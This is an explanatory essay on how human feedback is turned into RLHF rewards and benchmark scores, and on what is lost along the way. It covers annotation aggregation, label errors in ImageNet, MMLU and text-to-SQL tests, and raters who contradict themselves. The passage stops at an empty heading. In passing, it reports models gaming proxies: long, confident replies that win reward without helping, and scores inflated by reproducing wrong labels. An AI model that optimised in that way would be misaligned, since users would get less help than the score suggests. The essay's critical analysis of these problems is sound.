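# How human judgements become AI training signals and benchmark scores, and what is lost on the way

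## Judgements, preferences, needs and the scores made from them

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means the judgements people make about data or a model's answers. Developers turn these judgements into numbers, which are used to train models or to rank them on benchmarks and public leaderboards. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) distinguishes annotation, which is mostly objective tasks such as marking the objects in a photograph, from feedback collection, which is mostly subjective tasks such as deciding which of two answers is better. Crowdworkers hired through firms such as Scale AI and Prolific do most of the large-scale labelling, while doctors, lawyers and other specialists do some of it at a higher price.

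Several steps separate a user's need from the score that people often read as a measure of it. A person has a need and forms a preference about how to meet it. Someone, often a different person, records a judgement on a form. A developer combines that judgement with many others into a label or a score, then uses the result to train or rank a model. Some information is lost at every step, and following a single case is the easiest way to see what.

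### From a headache to a ranking

Suppose a man at home has a stiff neck and a sudden headache, the worst of his life. He may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in which case he needs a hospital at once. He doesn't know that, and he wants to hear that it is nothing and go back to sleep. His preference already differs from his need before he types anything.

A person who asks a chatbot about a terrible headache may not mention that their neck is stiff or that the pain began suddenly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and had them use either a chatbot or their usual sources. The team read 30 of the chatbot conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the relevant information. Two participants described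 the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

A developer might show an annotator those two replies and ask which is better. The annotator is not ill, sees only the text, and will never learn what happened to the man. She may choose the emergency advice because she recognises the danger, or the dark-room reply because it is warmer and the other looks alarmist. Survey researchers divide answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response, and Eckman and colleagues point out that errors can occur at all four stages. The layout of the form also affects the answers. In an experiment they describe, the share of "offensive language" labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same labelling task.

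The form an annotator fills in records only part of the judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five- and eight-point scales on which an annotator can mark one reply as slightly or much better than the other. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the judgement. Annotators usually have no place on the form to give their reasons. The record also doesn't show whether either reply was good, because one is chosen over the other even when both are bad.

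The annotators' judgements are then combined, but annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces their errors to the item (an ambiguous message), the person (no medical knowledge) and the situation (the end of a long shift). Sometimes they disagree without error because the question has more than one defensible answer. A plain majority vote discards these differences, so a nurse's vote for the hospital counts the same as a tired worker's misclick.

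If the purpose is training, developers use the comparison in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons like the one above and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single number. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns wins and losses into scores. The language model then produces many new replies, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

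The method is attractive because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one or write down a rule for what makes it good. But it combines warmth, length, confidence and correct medical advice into one number, and nobody can tell from that number which of them led to the annotator's choice.

When the purpose is to rank models, the same kind of comparison counts as a vote, and the votes determine the order. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choosing. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, a difference that a single overall ranking hides. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but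 in 65% when they compared the models on trust, ethics and safety. The second figure is troubling for the man with the headache, because people mostly saw no difference between the models on the quality he most depends on, so their overall votes were mostly based on something else.

### Words that are easy to confuse

A *judgement* here is a person's answer to a question about an item, such as "this reply is better" or "this comment is offensive". A *preference* is the person's own ranking of one option above another. The two can differ because an annotator may follow instructions that go against her own taste, or click at random. Lambert, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, makes a related distinction between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). A preferred answer is not necessarily correct, but a dataset with columns labelled "chosen" and "rejected" makes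 it easy to confuse the two.

*Benefit* is how much better off a person is for having used a system, measured by outcomes rather than by how much the person liked it. A *need* is something a person must have to avoid harm or reach an important end, whether or not they want it. Philosophers dispute the details of that definition, but the headache is a clear case of need on any account. The man could like the dark-room reply very much, get no benefit from it, and still need a surgeon. A person can also benefit without having a need met, as when a chatbot saves someone ten minutes on a birthday poem.

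A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models, and it is nearly always a proxy for something broader. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it does so by giving models school word problems and checking whether their answers exactly match the right ones. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K has construct validity to the extent that models solve its problems by reasoning rather than from memory. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. The other papers presented none, though their benchmarks may still be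 valid.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target stops measuring well. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The short wording comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. A measure normally rises with the quality it stands for, but people trying to raise the measure will find the easiest ways to do it, and many of those don't improve the quality. Lambert's examples from RLHF include long, confident-sounding replies that score well without helping more. For benchmarks, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards the raters' preferences. Targets can still be useful, because in the typical course Lambert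 describes, real quality rises with the proxy for a while and only later falls. Much therefore depends on how hard developers optimize for the proxy.

### How ergonomics judges a tool

Engineers judged tools by their effects on users long before chatbots existed. The central concept in their discipline, called human factors or ergonomics, is usability. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), international standard 9241-11, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a system, product or service to achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of ...". Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional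 responses meet their needs and expectations.

Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, so a chatbot is usable only for particular people with a particular goal in a particular context. In the headache example, an evaluator would have to name the users (adults at home without medical training), the goal (choosing the right level of care) and the context (at night, in pain, on a phone), then watch such people use the chatbot and record what they decide to do. The man who goes contentedly to bed would count as a failure of effectiveness, however satisfied he said he was. ISO lists avoidance of harm from use as a separate outcome, and includes harm to people other than the user.

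A comparison form captures very little of this. The annotator usually isn't the specified user, nobody has specified the goal or the context, and one click combines effectiveness and satisfaction. The click hardly reflects efficiency, because the annotator doesn't spend the time a user would.

People use chatbots for thousands of purposes, and nobody can run a separate study for each combination of users, goal and setting. The standard defines the concept but does not specify methods for evaluating it. Pairwise comparisons are cheap to collect and work for any prompt, which is a strong practical reason to use them as a proxy but does not show that they are a good one.

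### Four premises

Anyone who takes a model's high score as evidence that it gives people what they need relies on an inference with four premises:

1. The choices that people record reflect their preferences.
2. Combining those choices into a label, a reward or a ranking keeps what matters in them.
3. A higher score predicts more benefit to the people who use the model.
4. Satisfying people's preferences meets their needs.

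Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) give a longer list of this kind in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. It runs from the assumption that human preferences exist at all to the presumption that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values. They call an item an assumption if an academic theory supports it, and a presumption if engineers adopted it as working practice. The premise about combining belongs largely with the presumptions. RLHF adds up different people's preferences, although economists have argued for decades over whether this can be done, and theorems in social choice theory prove that no method of doing it satisfies every reasonable criterion of fairness.

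In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether recorded answers are preferences before asking how to combine them, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Careless answers cancel out in a large enough sample if the errors are random. But if annotators who know no medicine tend to favour the calmer reply to a medical question, a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain.

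The evidence on whether scores predict benefit is mixed. Lambert reports that training on preferences made chatbots somewhat better to use and also improved their mathematics and coding, where correctness can be checked. But the medical trial by Bean and colleagues found that models' accuracy on exam questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the same models. The result is evidence against inferring benefit from benchmark scores, but because the trial used exam scores, it doesn't show how well preference scores would have predicted benefit.

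The claim that satisfying people's preferences meets their needs differs from the others because better data collection cannot fix it. Even if the man with the headache had filled in the form himself, attentively and sincerely, he might still have chosen the reply that let him go back to sleep. The usual defence, that people are on the whole better judges of their own interests than anyone who would overrule them, is plausible for a choice between two birthday poems. It is much weaker when someone lacks a fact that would change their mind, and people often go to a chatbot because they lack a fact.

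Some of the four premises can hold even if others fail. A researcher can test the link between score and benefit directly, by giving some people higher-scoring models and others lower-scoring ones and measuring how each group fares. If the people with the higher-scoring models reliably did better, the score would be useful even if half the recorded choices reflected no real preference, much as an entrance exam can predict good students without anyone knowing exactly what it measures. But this result would only be evidence about benefit, and probably only about average benefit. A model could do very well on this test if it saved a thousand people ten minutes each but told one man with a bleed around the brain to go to bed.

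## Labels and benchmarks: how many people's answers become one score

Researchers combined many people's answers into single labels long before anyone compared chatbots. Labels are the easiest place to check whether combining judgements keeps what matters in them, because there is often a right answer. For example, whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and anyone who doubts the label can look at the photograph.

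### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what is in them. It became famous in 2012, when a deep neural network won its yearly contest by a large margin, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The contest used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test.

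*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's images were labelled. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched for images of each category in several languages. They then posted the results on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Annotators saw a set of candidate images and the definition of one category, such as Burmese cat, with a link to Wikipedia. They were asked to pick out the images that contained one, even if it was half hidden or the scene was cluttered.

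Several annotators judged each image independently, and the team kept it only if a convincing majority said it belonged to the category. The number of votes needed depended on the category. For each one, at least ten people voted on an initial sample of images, and the team used their votes to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category given a particular pattern of answers. For the remaining images, they collected votes until that probability passed a threshold. An image might need five annotators to be accepted as a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be accepted as a cat.

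Annotation is fast, low-paid work. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes a later repeat of the ImageNet task that paid US annotators $1.50 to go through 480 images, about a third of a cent per image. To earn $10 an hour at that rate, an annotator would have to judge almost one image a second.

The model assigns one category to each image, and its accuracy is the share of images on which that category matches the label. The annotators had a different task. They said whether a photograph contained, for example, a computer mouse, while the model has to choose a single category for a photograph that may also show a keyboard, a phone and a desk. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that 33.3% of them contain things from more than one category. The original label on such an image typically records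 what somebody had typed into the search engine.

### Two ways to count three votes

Suppose three annotators say whether a photograph shows a Burmese cat. One is right 90% of the time and says yes. The other two are each right 60% of the time and say no. A majority vote gives no.

A different rule asks how probable these three votes would be under each possible truth:

- If it is a Burmese cat, the probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
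- If it isn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the same three votes give the opposite label. Under this rule, the better annotator's vote multiplies the odds of the answer she chooses by 9, while each weaker annotator's vote multiplies them by 1.5, so six weaker annotators would be needed to outvote her.

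In practice, nobody knows the annotators' accuracies in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each annotator matches them. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The full method keeps a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, because an annotator may often miss Burmese cats but never report one that isn't there.

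Even a simple majority vote is usually more accurate than individual annotators. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) reports a case in which annotators labelling photographs were right 69.2% of the time on average, while the majority label was right for 76.9% of images, with only about two and a half annotators per image. But both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method depend on annotators making their mistakes independently. If most annotators think that any brown cat is Burmese, Dawid and Skene's method could even do worse than the majority vote on other items, because it would treat the one person who knows about cats as unreliable and reduce her weight everywhere.

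### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often can't check annotators against the truth, so they check them against each other. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two people agree, but this can be high just by chance. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments, each mark 80 as acceptable, and agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 80 comments at random to mark as acceptable, they would still have agreed on about 68: 64 that both marked as acceptable (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 that neither did (0.2 × 0.2).

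Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Here, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.375, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had said yes half the time, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.6. A low kappa can therefore result from careless annotators or from a set of comments that are nearly all acceptable. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. For larger groups, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa if everyone labels every item and Krippendorff's alpha if they don't.

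Kappa doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their rules were strict enough to produce high agreement, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What later audits found

The ImageNet team had independent checkers review images from 80 categories, and they found 99.7% of the labels correct. The team later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five errors. Volkov and colleagues, however, estimated that about 12% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. The team had split the test and validation images at random from one pool, so most of the difference probably comes from how people checked the labels.

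Most people couldn't tell a Saharan horned viper from a sidewinder, an American species, so they have little reason to object when a photograph of a sidewinder is labelled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced one such photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Their seven annotators weren't specialists either, but they trained for the job, studied similar categories together before labelling, and could look at several models' suggestions. They also rewrote some of the category definitions, so part of the 12% may reflect changed definitions more than corrected mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

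Label errors became a general worry after Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used models to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five annotators and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches, with ImageNet at 6%. Experts who checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images found problems with 16% of them, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. That figure is higher than 12% largely because it includes images with two correct labels.

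Label errors limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents in which about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same share of errors, a model that always gave the correct category would score about 89.5%. The audit discusses a score of 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. Models can do this by using near-duplicates, which exist in the training data for about 35% of the test pages, or identification codes on the pages, which alone let a classifier score 69%.

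In other cases, wrong labels make a model look less able than it is. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports corrections to a test of whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Of the 211 items whose label changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 and from right to wrong on 5. A model that had memorised the original published answers would have scored worse after the correction.

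### Whether corrections change the rankings

Label errors don't affect which model ranks best if they lower every model's score by the same amount. This was roughly true for ImageNet as a whole in 2021, when Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models and found that removing the errors left their order largely unchanged. But when they looked only at the images with a clearly wrong label and scored the models against the corrected one, the order nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation they offer is that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, and so did well on the wrong labels and badly on the corrected ones.

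The 2026 relabelling shows a similar pattern. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05 percentage points from the new labels, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1. Some gain was expected because the new scoring accepts any of several correct answers. Among images with a single correct label that differs from the original, GPT-5.4 was right on 46% and EVA-02 on 36%, though EVA-02 remained far ahead overall. So label errors give an advantage to models that learned from the same kind of labels, and they matter most when someone compares such a model with one that didn't.

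Much larger changes occur where more of the labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two tests of turning a question in English into a database query. Experts found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% in the other. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official answer also counted kindergarten. The team corrected 100 examples and retested 16 systems, whose ranks changed by up to nine places. One system went from seventh to first as its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. The sample was small, but before the corrections it ranked the systems much as the full test did (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32.

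A large change in rank can reflect only a small difference in score. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all its questions are faulty, but in virology 57 of the 100 they checked were. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were unclear or had several right answers. After the faulty questions were removed, one version of Meta's Llama rose from 16th place in virology to joint first. But it had started only three percentage points behind the leaders, and on the 43 remaining questions a single answer separated joint first place from joint fifth. A ranking of models that close together would be unstable even with perfect labels.

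Benchmark makers can also concentrate label errors without meaning to. When models do too well on a test, its makers often keep only the items that models get wrong. This selects for mislabelled items, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 models all failed on and found that 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers, though correcting those moved the top ten models by two places at most. The effect can be avoided. For ImageNet-A, another such benchmark, people picked out clear images from those that models had failed on, and Guo found no more errors there than in ordinary ImageNet.

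Errors also spread from one benchmark to the next. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items on which the stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Another language model, rather than human experts, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Several errors came unchanged from older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In one item about Japanese business etiquette, the answer labelled as better included the claim that women are expected to lead meetings. Benchmark makers sometimes go back and screen their items, as OpenAI did for the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but most labels don't change after release.

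### When annotators disagree for a reason

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label and that an annotator who disagrees has missed it. That is clearly true for some tasks. Kraus and Kroll give the example of counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document. Two people with different totals can't both be right, and they can resolve the disagreement by counting again. With a blurred photograph, careful annotators may disagree about what they see, and the picture doesn't show who is right. When people judge whether a joke is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and they may still disagree after fully understanding the joke and each other.

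Benchmarks often give each question a single official answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility, and had 117 people answer them. On average, people gave the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they gave it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

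The team chose benchmarks on subjective matters, so the figure doesn't apply to tests of arithmetic. They also asked people how confident they were, which helps to separate uncertainty from disagreement. On some of the irony items, answers clustered at both ends of the scale, and both groups were confident. A majority label would record half of these people as wrong, even though they were not guessing.

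*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and examines what majority voting does to differences of value. Studies in the review found that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. In another study, researchers let users choose whose judgements a system should follow, like picking a jury. Changing the jury changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic. The reviewers conclude that majority labels usually reflect the view of the largest group of annotators, which is often Western, white and male. Annotators who fear losing their pay may also answer as they think the client would.

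Suppose 20% of people would find a comment degrading, all for the same good reason, and the other 80% would not. With five annotators drawn at random, the majority label will be "degrading" about 6% of the time. With fifty, it almost never will be. Adding annotators reduces random error, but here it also removes the minority's view more reliably. Dawid and Skene's method reduces the minority's influence further, because it treats people who regularly differ from the rest as inaccurate and gives their labels less weight on every comment.

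How often this happens is less clear. *The Consensus Trap* is a thematic review and doesn't estimate how many labels in common datasets would change if minority views counted for more. Its search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which favour papers by people who already suspected a problem. The 14% figure is useful because it comes from an experiment, but it concerns toxic comments, where values probably matter a lot.

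One good defence of the single label is that many tasks have right answers. The snake in Utah was a sidewinder however many people voted for the viper, and there was no reason to treat those votes as a valuable perspective. Ying and colleagues exempt tasks such as proving theorems and predicting protein structures from their criticism for this reason. Even where values differ, somebody often has to make one decision. A moderator, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. Moderators therefore need a rule for deciding, but the outcome isn't a fact about the comment, and if a dataset stores only the outcome, nobody can apply a different rule later.

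Once individual votes have been collected, keeping them costs almost nothing. Researchers collected about 50 votes per image for CIFAR-10, a small image collection, and Ying and colleagues report that models trained on the full spread of votes performed better on unfamiliar images than models trained on the majority label. Finding out why people voted as they did costs much more. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 annotators explain how their background affected their judgements of whether a text was fair. The two rounds of judging took an average of 32 minutes per annotator, at £9 an hour. That might be affordable for a few hundred contested items, but not for a million photographs. The same choice between keeping disagreement and averaging it away comes up when annotators compare chatbot answers.

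### From accuracy to ability

Even with perfect labels, a score of 90% on GSM8K shows that a model can reason mathematically only if the problems are a fair sample of mathematical reasoning, the model didn't already know the answers, and it didn't gain or lose marks for something else, such as the format of its replies.

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers handle this step in *Measuring what Matters*, the review that found evidence of construct validity in only about half of the articles. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. From these, 29 experts selected and read the final 445, answering 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a relative of Cohen's kappa. This is moderate agreement, so the review's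 percentages are best read as approximate.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those for words like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 12.3% took all their items from data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. The reviewers give the example of an exam written for students without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model would handle awkward ones. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. With such a check, readers would have known to be cautious about the virology rankings.

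Many of these articles give no reason to believe the claim about ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to supply one with statistics. Kearns, who also worked on *Measuring what Matters*, borrows from psychology. Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they ask many questions and look for a common factor behind the answers. Researchers have tried the same with language models, treating each benchmark as a question. But larger models do better at nearly everything, so the common factor mostly measures size. Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from size, but it treats every score as exact, and the abilities it extracts fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

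Kearns combines the two methods. In his model, size influences a few underlying abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and every score also contains some error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It described the data more simply than the psychologists' method and was better than the computer scientists' at predicting scores on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it. That is a stronger test than most benchmark makers attempt. But the predicted scores were also benchmark scores, so the result shows that the benchmarks have something in common, but not that it is reasoning.

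Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, the problems of any single benchmark should matter less when there are many. The same argument supports asking five annotators instead of one, and in both cases it works only if the errors are independent. But benchmarks often share errors. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and the mistakes that Land and Bikel traced to GSM8K had spread through such reuse. If several tests contain the same fault, a common factor drawn from them will contain it too. Finding the fault would require comparing the tests with something other than another benchmark, and 31.2% of the articles in the review compared their benchmarks with a more realistic setting.

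## Preferences: whether a recorded choice reflects a real one

Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Unlike the question of whether a photograph shows a cat, this one has no right answer. A developer who pays people to answer such questions and trains a model on their answers assumes that the answers reflect preferences those people really have.

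### Four things a click can record

Suppose an annotator compares two poems about goldfish and clicks on the first. She may have a settled preference, such as a lifelong liking for rhyming couplets, and would make the same choice next month. Or she may never have thought about what makes a goldfish poem good, and choose the first because the second mentions a three-second memory, which she finds a little unkind. Her reason is real, but on another day she might have noticed something else. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. She may also have no view and click only because the task requires it, which political scientists call a non-attitude. Or the click may be an artefact of the form, because she tends to pick whatever is on the left.

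The form stores the same thing in all four cases. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into the differences between them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions, asked by interviewers on different occasions. On several issues the two sets of answers were barely related. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

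The evidence for constructed preferences comes from psychology. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. No single ranking of the two gambles could produce both answers. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people choose differently depending on whether an experimenter describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost.

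A recorded choice can be an artefact of how the options were arranged. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them gave its position as a reason.

The obvious way to tell these cases apart is to ask again. Suppose 60% of an annotator's choices follow settled preferences and the other 40% are coin flips. If she judges the same pairs a second time, she will repeat all of the first group and about half of the second, so she will agree with herself 80% of the time. More generally:

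share of settled choices = 2 × (agreement with oneself) − 1

Suppose an annotator comparing two responses always repeats her choice when she has a real preference and picks at random when she doesn't. If she agrees with herself 80% of the time, two in five of her choices are random. Rewording the question can similarly reveal constructed preferences, and swapping the left and right responses can reveal position effects.

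Repeating a comparison won't reveal that an annotator is consistently answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and comforting to another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid alarming them. Annotators who rank these aims differently will choose different replies, even though all of them may have real and stable preferences.

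### The same person, asked twice

Developers rarely pay for the same judgement twice, so there is little data on whether annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found some in two public datasets.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants came from 75 countries and chose their own topics, though the researchers steered most conversations towards values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

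The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 150 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, but no answers from models. Each of 100 people rated every request from 0 for completely benign to 100 for the most harmful. The researchers chose many borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They counted 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One PRISM participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same correct explanation about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for dangerous ways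 to manipulate a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

These examples are more persuasive than the totals. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two answers weren't identical, so the participant may have had a good reason to score them differently. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs, roughly the number one would get by pairing the rival answers to each opening message. If so, it mostly reflects participants scoring different answers differently, as the researchers had asked them to.

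The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the two requests differently in four of those pairs. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. In 106 cases an annotator rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers considered correct, yet these cases count towards the 240.

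The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. For these, 71% of annotators scored both versions within 15 points of each other, and 17% scored them more than 30 points apart. The share above 30 points ranged from 5% for a harmless question about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for the reactor requests. Three pairs are very few, but the 17% is probably the study's best estimate of how often wording alone changes a judgement by a lot.

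### Whether the raters had no opinion

To find out why the scores changed, Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 PRISM cases in which the message, the answer and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In one case, a participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. Another participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. The researchers called this an artefact because anyone who had read the reply would have seen that it had failed.

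Nobody can directly observe that a person has no opinion, so the researchers inferred it partly from the content. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, and so classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. They looked only at scores that had changed, so the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 also has a less damaging explanation. PRISM participants saw several answers at once, so the same greeting might look poor beside a livelier one and excellent beside a reply that made no sense. Someone who scored each answer relative to the others shown could give the same greeting three different scores and still choose consistently between any two answers. Kirk and colleagues concede that the slider adds noise within one person's ratings, and developers who train models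 usually ask for comparisons instead.

Other results suggest that the ratings contain real opinions. In PluriHarms, most people's scores varied less among requests on the same theme than among requests drawn at random from everything they had rated. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted individuals' ratings better after being adapted to those individuals, which wouldn't happen if the ratings were pure noise. Some of the improvement may come just from learning who tends to use the high end of the scale.

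The PRISM results are less reassuring. Before the conversations, participants said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, but their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a particular model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the model or the task design may explain this, but it is also consistent with people forming their preferences as they went along.

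### Removing the inconsistent annotators

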